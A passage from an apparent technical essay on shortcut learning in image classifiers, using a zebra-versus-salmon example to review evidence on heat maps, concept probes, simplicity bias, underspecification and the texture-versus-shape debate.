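Researchers can grade a heat map only if they know what it should show. To know this in advance, Zhou and colleagues gathered photographs of similar-looking bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds themselves gave no evidence of the label. They then altered the pictures with one label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its hue. Seventy of their hundred networks labelled more than 95% of new pictures correctly, which they could have done only by using the alteration.

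Nearly all the importance in these networks' heat maps should have fallen inside the altered area. The best of five methods was SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. It put 69% of the importance there on average. The area covered 40% of the picture, so a random heat map would have put about 40% there. SHAP was better than chance but far from correct, and its success depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

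The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the network was responding to its absence. This would be a problem for the habitat rule, which labels an image "zebra" because it contains no water. A heat map has no obvious place to mark missing water.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heat maps respond to what a network has learned or to whatever stands out in the picture. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the 80/20 version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer matched the animal. Networks trained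 on the balanced version stayed at about 89% on every test set.

The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods tested, including two forms of relevance propagation, gave pixels under a watermark roughly twice the average importance, and gave the same pixels about the average when there was no watermark. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network came from the 80/20 or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar pictures.

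They then stored the images with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but with two of the methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. In another experiment, they darkened or lightened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had helped to predict the label in training.

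These results challenge the best-known success of relevance propagation, the source tag on the horse images, because the heat map might have marked the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. Three points weaken this challenge. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so some of the importance the maps gave to watermarks was justified. The researchers also discarded the plus and minus signs in the maps, and those signs might have helped distinguish the networks. Finally, removing the tag from the horse images changed the classifier's answer, which is evidence independent of the heat map.

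### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Someone using an explanation tool on a real classifier usually hasn't planted a cue in it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared what tools reveal when the user knows which cue to look for and when the user doesn't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and trained networks to associate one label with a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had given other labels. They counted the network as "spurious" if more than 85% of its answers switched to the associated label, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the cue and label.

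When the tag was known, heat maps from the spurious networks marked it, but maps from normal networks often did too. The table shows how similar each method's heat maps are to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. All four methods use gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
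|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the two kinds of network are almost indistinguishable, and with the plain gradient, the network that doesn't rely on the cue looks slightly more reliant on it than the one that does. Clark and colleagues would expect this result for a conspicuous tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

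To imitate a user who does not know the cue, they also compared heat maps on pictures without it. They concluded that these maps did not reveal the defect for the tag or the stripes. For three of the methods, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, so they did differ. But a user with one classifier has no normal network to compare it with, and even a map that differs can hardly point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

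When the researchers tested for each cue specifically, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. Rane and colleagues report less favourable results for TCAV. The results may differ because a concept vector's false alarms depend on what else varies between the pictures used to fit it, and a tag on an X-ray is easier to isolate than water in a photograph of a salmon.

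Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for the spurious classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of the most influential training pictures, it was 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not make them reject the classifier. Telling participants about possible spurious cues lowered the rating to 2 in the TCAV group and left it at 3 in the others. This result is weaker than that of the wolf and husky experiment, where many students had already noticed the snow.

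### Random networks and a dead salmon

Another check is to explain a network that has learned nothing. Neuroscientists did something similar in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 places and a 5% threshold, about 50 would pass by chance.

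Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on explaining neural networks has a similar problem. They set the weights of BERT, a language network, to random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They also cite experiments in which heat maps remained plausible after researchers randomised a trained network's weights.

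A finding from a random network can reflect real differences between pictures, because even an untrained network turns different pictures into different activity. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from one, so a probe might also detect blue rivers there. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. In their test on probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

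They call this check "a very low bar", and a water probe could pass it by detecting fish instead of water. A network trained to recognise fish separates fish from zebras better than a random copy does. In typical photographs the fish are in water and the zebras are not, so the probe would also find water more accurately using the trained network, even if that network never uses water to classify.

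Defenders of heat maps object that the check can penalise accurate explanations. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) argues that randomising some layers may leave the pattern of activity, and even the output, largely intact. An accurate explanation should then also change little, which would count against it in the check, while noisy maps change easily and pass. A heat map that changes little after randomisation is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof of a fault.

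Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For the classifier with the score max(w, f), "it uses water" and "it uses fish" both predict every answer on ordinary photographs. Looking inside the network may not show which explanation is right. They cite experiments in which a behaviour continued after researchers disabled components that had seemed important, because other components could also produce it.

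### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a picture and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

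Suppose two models use only one feature, the share of a picture that water covers, which is 80% in the photograph and 0% in the baseline. Model A's salmon score rises to 1 by the time water covers half the picture, then stays there. Model B's score stays at 0 until water covers 70%, then rises to 1 at 80%. Both scores rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the photograph, so a complete method must give water an importance of 1 in each model. But reducing the water to 75% leaves model A's score unchanged and halves model B's.

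The theorem extends this to models with many features. Someone uses the importance scores to decide whether the model is sensitive to a feature near this particular picture. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly saying yes, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly saying no. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than flipping a coin. The proof requires that the possible models include fairly simple functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes in question.

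The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that SHAP's scores cannot guarantee the right answer without further assumptions, not that SHAP fails on any particular trained classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. On digits, clothing and small colour photographs, every method they tried performed about as well as guessing, including LIME, which the theorem does not cover. However, these tests changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. A river covers thousands of pixels, so the poor results provide little evidence about whether a heat map can find one.

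*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that methods that score each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups instead. That would correctly credit "water and fish" as a pair, but it would not show which of the two the classifier would follow.

Bilodeau and colleagues do offer a method that works, which is to change the feature and run the model again. For one feature, the chance of detecting a real effect after n random changes is at least

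1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the range over which the feature changes, and L is the steepest rate at which the score can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost grows very quickly, and for ten features together it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

### Proposing a cue and then testing it

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and reply that an explanation is only the start of an investigation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then confirm by intervening. For example, if a heat map or probe suggests that the classifier uses water as a cue, an experimenter changes the water in the image and records the classifier's output.

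The reply works well for the ambiguous flank. Once the heat map has highlighted it, an experimenter can test different cues by recolouring the stripes, breaking them up or altering the outline. The heat map narrows the search but can't identify the cue by itself. The experimenter still has to think of the right properties to test, and an edit may introduce faults of its own.

Controlled changes can mislead when cues are redundant, because removing either cue alone leaves the score unchanged and neither seems to matter. The experimenter has to vary the cues together. For two suspected cues, four pictures are enough: a salmon and a zebra, each with and without water. If the salmon score is max(w, f), the zebra in water scores 1, which shows that water alone is enough to produce a high salmon score. Without a short list of suspected cues, the number of tests grows quickly, since ten image regions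 can be hidden in 1,023 combinations.

Editing the photograph is a sound way to test whether the classifier uses water, because removing the river from the photograph doesn't change the anatomy-only classifier's score. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a method that generates versions of a picture that differ in the concept. But researchers often edit the network's internal activity instead, along the direction that the water probe supplies. A salmon in water sits at (1, 1). Subtracting everything along the faulty direction (0.71, 0.71) moves it to (0, 0), and the salmon score falls from 1 to 0. This appears to confirm that the classifier uses water, but the score fell because the edit removed the anatomy signal along with the water signal. With the correct direction, (1, 0), the activity moves to (0, 1) and the score stays at 1.

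Separating the concepts afterwards also solves only part of the problem. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit each concept vector independently, so correlated concepts can end up with similar vectors, and it tries to separate them. But if water and fish always appear together in the photographs, their vectors are identical, and no calculation on them can recover which part belongs to which concept.

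The reply also works only if the tool identifies the right cue to test. Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues who knew of no cue had nothing to test, and a method that mainly highlights conspicuous features will seldom highlight a faint blur. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train another classifier that must use a known cue and check that the tool finds it before they explain the real one. For the salmon, they could put a small brown patch where an angler's fingers would be and make it the only clue to the label. If the heat map for this test classifier misses the patch or merges it with the fish, a map for the real classifier that seems to mark only the fish is poor evidence that the classifier ignores fingers.

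## Which cue does training choose when both work?

When either the water or the fish is enough to label a photograph, the label doesn't determine which one a classifier will learn to use. Some researchers attribute the choice to the photographs, because a classifier that is never shown a salmon out of water has no examples that separate the two cues. Others attribute it to the learner, meaning the network's design and the procedure that adjusts its weights (the internal numbers set by training). A network with only two weights is small enough to show what the photographs and the learner each contribute.

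### A network with two weights

Let the label y be +1 for salmon and −1 for zebra. The habitat number h and the anatomy number a work as in the water probe example, with +1 for water or a fish and −1 for land or a zebra. Habitat enters the network k times as strongly as anatomy, perhaps because water covers more of the picture. The network adds the two up and answers "salmon" if the score is positive:

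s = w_h × kh + w_a × a

In the training photographs, habitat and anatomy always agree, so h = a = y and the score is (k × w_h + w_a) × y. Only the total in the brackets affects the fit. If the target total is 1 and k is 3, a habitat weight of 1/3 alone fits perfectly, as does an anatomy weight of 1 alone or any mixture that gives the same total.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each weight in small steps that reduce the error. Each step is proportional to the strength of the input, which is k for habitat and 1 for anatomy. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio k to 1 all the way, and training ends at

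w_h = k / (k² + 1) and w_a = 1 / (k² + 1)

Habitat contributes k × w_h, or k² / (k² + 1), of the score. Its advantage counts twice because it increases both the input and the weight. At k = 3, habitat's share is 90%.

A zebra in water now scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the network labels it a salmon. It also mislabels every other conflict image. The network still relies on both cues, because replacing a salmon's body with a zebra's while keeping the water lowers the score from 1 to 0.8.

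D'Amour and colleagues use the general form of this result for networks that train only their last layer. Among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds those with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, that sum is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for habitat alone and 1 for anatomy alone. This preference for small weights does not depend on which cue defines a fish.

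The result also depends on the starting weights. If the anatomy weight started at 0.8, training would only have to add the remaining 0.2, split nine to one in favour of habitat. The network would then get 18% of its score from habitat and 82% from anatomy, and it would classify every conflict image correctly.

A few conflict images in the training set also change the outcome, though slowly. Suppose 2% of the photographs are conflict images, every body is visible, and training minimises the squared error. Then only a classifier that uses anatomy alone fits the data perfectly, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But the model takes about thirty times as many steps to classify the conflict images correctly as it takes to bring the ordinary photographs to 90% of their target score. A developer who stopped training early would have a habitat classifier, much like the bird network that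 scored 6.7% on its worst group after one pass through the data. A large network can also memorise its few conflict images, which a model with two weights can't do.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this early advantage. If the habitat matches the animal in a share α of the photographs, the condition is

k × (2α − 1) > 1

which holds when the habitat weight grows faster than the anatomy weight at the start. In experiments with a linear model, the learning behaviour changed at this boundary. At k = 3, habitat only has to match the animal in more than two thirds of the photographs.

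### Networks that ignore the harder cue

Anatomy still supplies a tenth of the score in the two-weight network, but larger networks can ignore the weaker cue entirely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard networks on images that each had a handwritten digit above a vehicle. Images with one label had a 0 above a car, and images with the other had a 1 above a truck. All four networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random between test images, the networks' scores hardly changed, but when they swapped the digits, the scores became unrelated to the label. The vehicles were a good cue, since one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

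Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a cue needs to separate the labels. A measurement needs one cut-off if it is high for salmon and low for zebras, and two if salmon fall in the middle with zebras on both sides. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, given one cue of each kind, puts nearly all its weight on the cue with a single cut-off. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more rigorously and established it for networks of this kind.

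The bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another of their datasets, the simple cue alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the complex cues allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100%, but networks trained with it scored about 95%, even though an extra cue can't make the best possible rule less accurate. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue, the accuracy of the networks trained with it fell to chance.

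Two further results are closer to the zebra problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network meant to learn whether exactly one of two conditions holds, when a simpler cue also predicts the label. It proves that the simpler cue inevitably dominates when it correlates with the label as strongly as possible. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even from balanced data with no obvious shortcut, which is hard to attribute to a spurious correlation. The harm arises because one group is more complex for the network than another.

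Water may be a simpler cue than a zebra's body, but this is still only a guess. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues are simple, though in their own example of swans and bears the simple cue is colour, which is a feature of the animal. Stripes may also be easy to learn.

The number of photographs also affects whether a complex cue is worth learning. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of its exceptions. Suppose the anatomy rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the habitat rule and has no exceptions, while the habitat rule fails on 2% of photographs. Listing those failures takes about 0.14 bits per photograph, so the anatomy rule becomes the shorter description after roughly 7,100 photographs. If habitat and anatomy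 always agree, the habitat rule has no exceptions and remains the shorter description however many photographs are added. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks changed cues in the order that this kind of calculation predicts. They also describe cases where more data does harm, because it makes a complex but unreliable feature of the surroundings worth learning.

### Predictive cues and available cues

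*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the two-weight network, k is one form of availability.

They generated data with two noisy cues. The core cue was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue was right at most that often, but they multiplied its signal to make it more available. Some use of a predictive shortcut is sensible, so they compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

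shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

The result lies between −1 and +1, and one network scored 0.53. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If a cue was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Linear networks showed little bias, unlike the two-weight network, because the data differed. When cues are noisy and sometimes disagree, one weighting is better than all others, and a linear network can cancel an input's extra strength by giving it a smaller weight. In the two-weight example the cues never disagree, so no weighting is better than another, and input strength determines which cue the network relies on more.

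An approximate rule, derived for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative), is that the cue with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is availability and μ is a measure of predictivity. Suppose anatomy is right 90% of the time (μ = 1.28) and habitat is right 70% of the time (μ = 0.52). If anatomy has an availability of 1 and habitat has an availability of 3, their products are 1.28 and 1.57, so habitat has more influence even though it is less predictive.

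In pictures, size alone can make a cue available. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable cue. A river usually covers more of a photograph than the salmon in it, so it may be the more available cue.

They then trained the same design on pictures from the Waterbirds collection. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, or taking the colour out of the background all raised accuracy on these birds. This is good evidence that availability matters beyond toy data, although enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise.

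The two properties are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label. It also found a second shortcut in Waterbirds, the large number of land birds. This supports the earlier suspicion that some of the errors on Waterbirds come from defaulting to "landbird" rather than relying on the forest.

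### Many classifiers with the same accuracy

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Choosing five variables out of 30 gives about 140,000 possible equations. Many usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and each suggests that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) concludes that a modeller can't determine from the fit which model generated the data.

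D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a classifier might learn a shortcut. The first, which they call a structural failure, is that the shortcut improves accuracy on data like the training data, so any accurate classifier has to use it. The combined zebra and salmon classifier is an example, because habitat helps it when the body is hidden. The second is underspecification, where several rules, such as the habitat rule and the anatomy rule, are equally accurate and something arbitrary determines which one the classifier learns.

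Their experiment with fifty copies of ResNet-50 did not identify a cue, but one of their experiments with text did. They trained five copies of the language network BERT, then trained each copy further, 20 separate times, to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the networks' scores and people's stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a network associated a profession with women and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Reliance on a known shortcut therefore varied widely between networks that scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

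They found something similar in medical images. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, again differing only in the seed of their final training, varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but sample size would not easily explain all of the extra variation.

None of the networks trained on images of digits above vehicles relied on the vehicles, though some should have if training broke ties at random. The two-weight network can produce either the same result every time or results that vary between runs. When its starting weights are tiny, it always relies on the stronger input, and when they are large, the result depends on their starting values. So if training with different seeds leads to different cues, the photographs did not determine which cue was used.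 If every seed leads to water, anatomy may still have been enough to classify the photographs, and training may break the tie the same way each time.

### Texture against shape

The best-known dispute over whether the data or the learner determines which cue a classifier uses is about texture and shape. Researchers have changed the images and the training and compared the results more often for these two cues than for any others. The distinction doesn't match the one between habitat and anatomy, though, because stripes and scales are textures that belong to the animal.

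Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to repaint pictures in the texture of other pictures, producing images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

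They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, which is strong evidence that the network's design does not force it to use texture. In ordinary ImageNet, texture helps predict the label. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of repainted pictures, even when it was trained on repainted pictures too.

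Burgert, Stoll and colleagues later criticised the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the borrowed textures carried colour and bits of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. Participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background texture by removing it. This raised ordinary networks' shape scores by about as much as training on repainted pictures had in the original test.

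Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of the original accuracy was left. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, and weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges.

| Share of original accuracy kept | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
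|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the arrangement of small parts, and have no built-in texture bias. The first claim is less certain than the second. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling was therefore the stronger treatment, which may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also adds false edges between squares, and modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out, which could prepare a network for shuffled pictures.

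The same network design relied on different cues when trained on images from other fields. Removing colour hurt performance the most for many kinds of medical image, and the network relied more on texture for satellite images than for photographs of objects.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they matched the shape in the 2018 images only 4% of the time on average, and the texture 21%. People's agreement about the textures in those images was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a new set of images that the researchers made. The researchers also argue that suppression doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

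It is also unclear whether newer networks use cues more like people do. In the suppression tests, a network trained on pictures with captions came closest to people. But Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks' heat maps with the regions people had marked as useful for recognising objects. The match got worse once networks passed a certain accuracy, and some networks used background textures. The heat maps come from gradients and may only mark what is conspicuous, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from tests that change the picture.

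The 2018 results still show that ordinary ImageNet networks usually followed texture on the images tested, and that training on different pictures could reverse this preference. But the test images exaggerated texture's influence, so the results don't prove that convolutional networks have a fixed texture bias.

### Dividing the blame

Changing only the training procedure can also reverse a preference. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. They trained the same network once with ordinary gradient descent on small batches of pictures and once with Muon, a newer method that evens out the updates so that strong and weak cues develop at similar speeds. When the pixel and the digit disagreed, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the digit,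 while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel.

As the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice. The two-weight network behaves the same way when we compare gradient descent with a simple learner that always raises both weights equally. The table gives habitat's share of the score.

| Learner | Habitat three times as strong | Equally strong | Anatomy three times as strong |
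|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Both weights rise equally | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Switching to the second learner lowers the habitat figure by 15 points in the first column and raises it by 15 in the last. These changes cancel out in the average over the three columns, which misleadingly suggests that the learner has no effect. A fixed split, such as 70% data and 30% learner, is meaningless when the effect of one depends on the other.

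The measure of shortcut bias used by Hermann and colleagues can roughly divide the blame for a classifier's reliance on a shortcut between the data and the learner. Whatever reliance the best possible classifier would have comes from the data, and any excess comes from the learner. For Waterbirds the excess was large, so much of the reliance came from the learner. The training pictures contained enough birds in the wrong habitat for a better learner to do better. If habitat and anatomy never disagree, this method doesn't work, because a classifier that uses only habitat and one that uses only anatomy are both the best possible. The photographs are then responsible for leaving the choice open, and the learner for which cue it uses.

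An experiment could directly measure which cue networks learn to use. Experimenters would paste zebras and salmon onto land and water backgrounds. They would make 0%, 2% or 10% of the training set conflict images, such as a zebra on water, and have the animal fill either a small or a large part of the frame. They would train two network designs with two procedures each, using ten seeds for every combination, for a total of 240 networks. Each network would label the same test animals on both backgrounds, and the experimenters would count how often the label changed. The variation between seeds would show how much of the result is due to chance. The other comparisons would show how much depends on the pictures, on the network design and training procedure, and on the interaction between the pictures and those choices.

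All 240 networks would have to reach the same accuracy on ordinary photographs before they were compared. Otherwise, a network that learned slowly might seem to favor habitat only because the experimenters had stopped training it before the conflict images had any effect.

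## Is anatomy a safer rationale than habitat?

Suppose training settles on the animal's body and the classifier ignores water. It then avoids one kind of mistake, because a zebra keeps its stripes and legs when it walks into a river. But a body offers many cues, and the classifier may use only one of them. Each of these rules separates zebras from salmon:

- Stripes: a striped animal is a zebra, and any other is a salmon.
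- Legs: an animal with legs is a zebra, and any other is a salmon.
- Outline: a body that tapers smoothly at both ends is a salmon, and any other is a zebra.
- Arrangement of parts: a body that ends in an upright tail fin is a salmon, and any other is a zebra.

If the body is in clear view, all four rules label every zebra and salmon correctly in any habitat. Moving every zebra into water, the test that exposed the habitat rule, would therefore not distinguish the four rules, but testing them on new animals does. Neither label is right for a horse or a dolphin, but a zoologist who had to choose could pick the closer relative.

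| New animal | Closer relative | Stripes | Legs | Outline | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | zebra | salmon | zebra | zebra | zebra |
| Lionfish | salmon | zebra | salmon | zebra | salmon |
| Dolphin | zebra | salmon | salmon | salmon | zebra |
| Seahorse | salmon | salmon | salmon | zebra | zebra |

Each rule matches at least one animal to its more distant relative. The lionfish has stripes, and its long, spread fins break up the tapering outline, so rules based on stripes or outline match it to the zebra. The dolphin has no legs and is shaped like a salmon, so rules based on legs or outline match it to the salmon. The arrangement rule classifies the dolphin correctly because its tail lies flat, but it fails on the seahorse, which has no tail fin.

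All four cues are core features as Singla and colleagues define them, because they belong to the animal. They are also shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense if the classifier has to handle new animals.

### Spots on a sofa and stripes on a lionfish

Coat patterns can mislead a classifier. In an early example, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015) reported that CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified a photograph of a leopard-print sofa as a jaguar (category 290). Several commercial services also misclassified the sofa, at least after Khurshudov turned the picture on its side.

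Spots on a cat are good evidence of its species. Jaguars have large rosettes with a dot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots, so the pattern helps a network a lot in separating the three. Matching spots anywhere in the picture also works in any pose, while the jaw or paws may be out of view. A zoologist would look at the rosettes too, but only after seeing that the object was a cat. Khurshudov suggested that spotted sofas were too rare in the training pictures for the network to need that step. One sofa can't show how common the problem was, and Khurshudov didn't report a comparison with a plain sofa. The later experiments on texture and shape used many more pictures.

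Stripes link zebras to lionfish in much the same way. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for browsing the concepts that GoogLeNet responds to, without anyone naming them in advance. The tool cuts 50 pictures from each category into pieces, groups pieces that produce similar activity in the network, and scores each group's influence on the category with TCAV. From 143 ImageNet categories it produced 1,211 concepts, which it then grouped again across categories. In one of these larger groups, the two most influential concepts came from "zebra" and "lionfish", and both looked like stripes. The three most influential zebra concepts were all stripe patterns, while grassland and desert ranked lower.

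GoogLeNet has probably learned features other than stripes that distinguish a zebra from a lionfish, since it was trained to classify both. Training a classifier only on zebras and salmon would not require it to learn such features. TCAV is less reliable when concepts are correlated, so its scores are better evidence that the network responds to stripes than that it doesn't use the rest of the animal.

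The same analysis found a photograph of zebras that GoogLeNet had labelled "llama". The zebras were very small, and the tool found no stripe concepts in the picture, which left mostly grass and sky. A classifier may therefore use anatomy for a nearby zebra and habitat for a distant one, and explanations of close-up photographs would not show the switch to habitat.

Models can also rely on smaller details instead of outline. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a panda that GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, called a cat twice and a tiger once. Three other models also named the wrong animal every time. The paper attributes the errors to the models using ear shape and stripe colour without putting together the whole silhouette. This is only one picture, but every wrong answer named an animal with some of the right parts.

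### Features taught to people

One way to judge a network's anatomy cues is to compare them with the ones people learn. In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) trained a network on camera-trap pictures of 20 species from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. It labelled 87.5% of the test pictures correctly, with accuracy ranging from 95.2% for civets to 54.3% for reedbuck. The researchers made heat maps for nine random pictures of each species and compared the highlighted features with the descriptions that trained human observers use.

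They measured the agreement with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × |N ∩ P| / (|N| + |P|)

where N is the set of features the network uses and P is the set people use. If the network used four features, people used five, and three were the same, the result would be 6/9, or 0.67. The average across species was 0.69. For baboons, both used the face and tail. For impala, the network used the horns, the black streaks on the rump and the line above the white belly, as people do. It also used black spots between the hind legs and the belly, which the researchers had overlooked and now consider a useful feature.

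This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers call the comparison informal, and they scored it themselves, with at least two of four people agreeing on each match. Heat maps and field descriptions also both emphasise conspicuous features, so they would probably overlap somewhat even if the network used the features differently.

In a second, less reassuring analysis of the same network, the researchers looked for the internal units whose activity gave the most information about each species. For porcupines, the top unit responded to palm plants, the second to quills, and the third to bodies with faces. The network labelled 89.2% of the porcupines correctly, but the researchers had split the pictures at random, so the test set could include the same cameras and palms as the training set. A heat map that highlighted the quills would have been accurate but incomplete, and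 a user could still have missed the palms.

The network's internal activity also grouped species largely by appearance and little by ancestry. Porcupines, which are rodents, ended up beside warthogs and bushpigs. People who identify animals by sight might group them similarly, but a zoologist knows the resemblance is superficial.

### When the summary of the legs includes the rest of the animal

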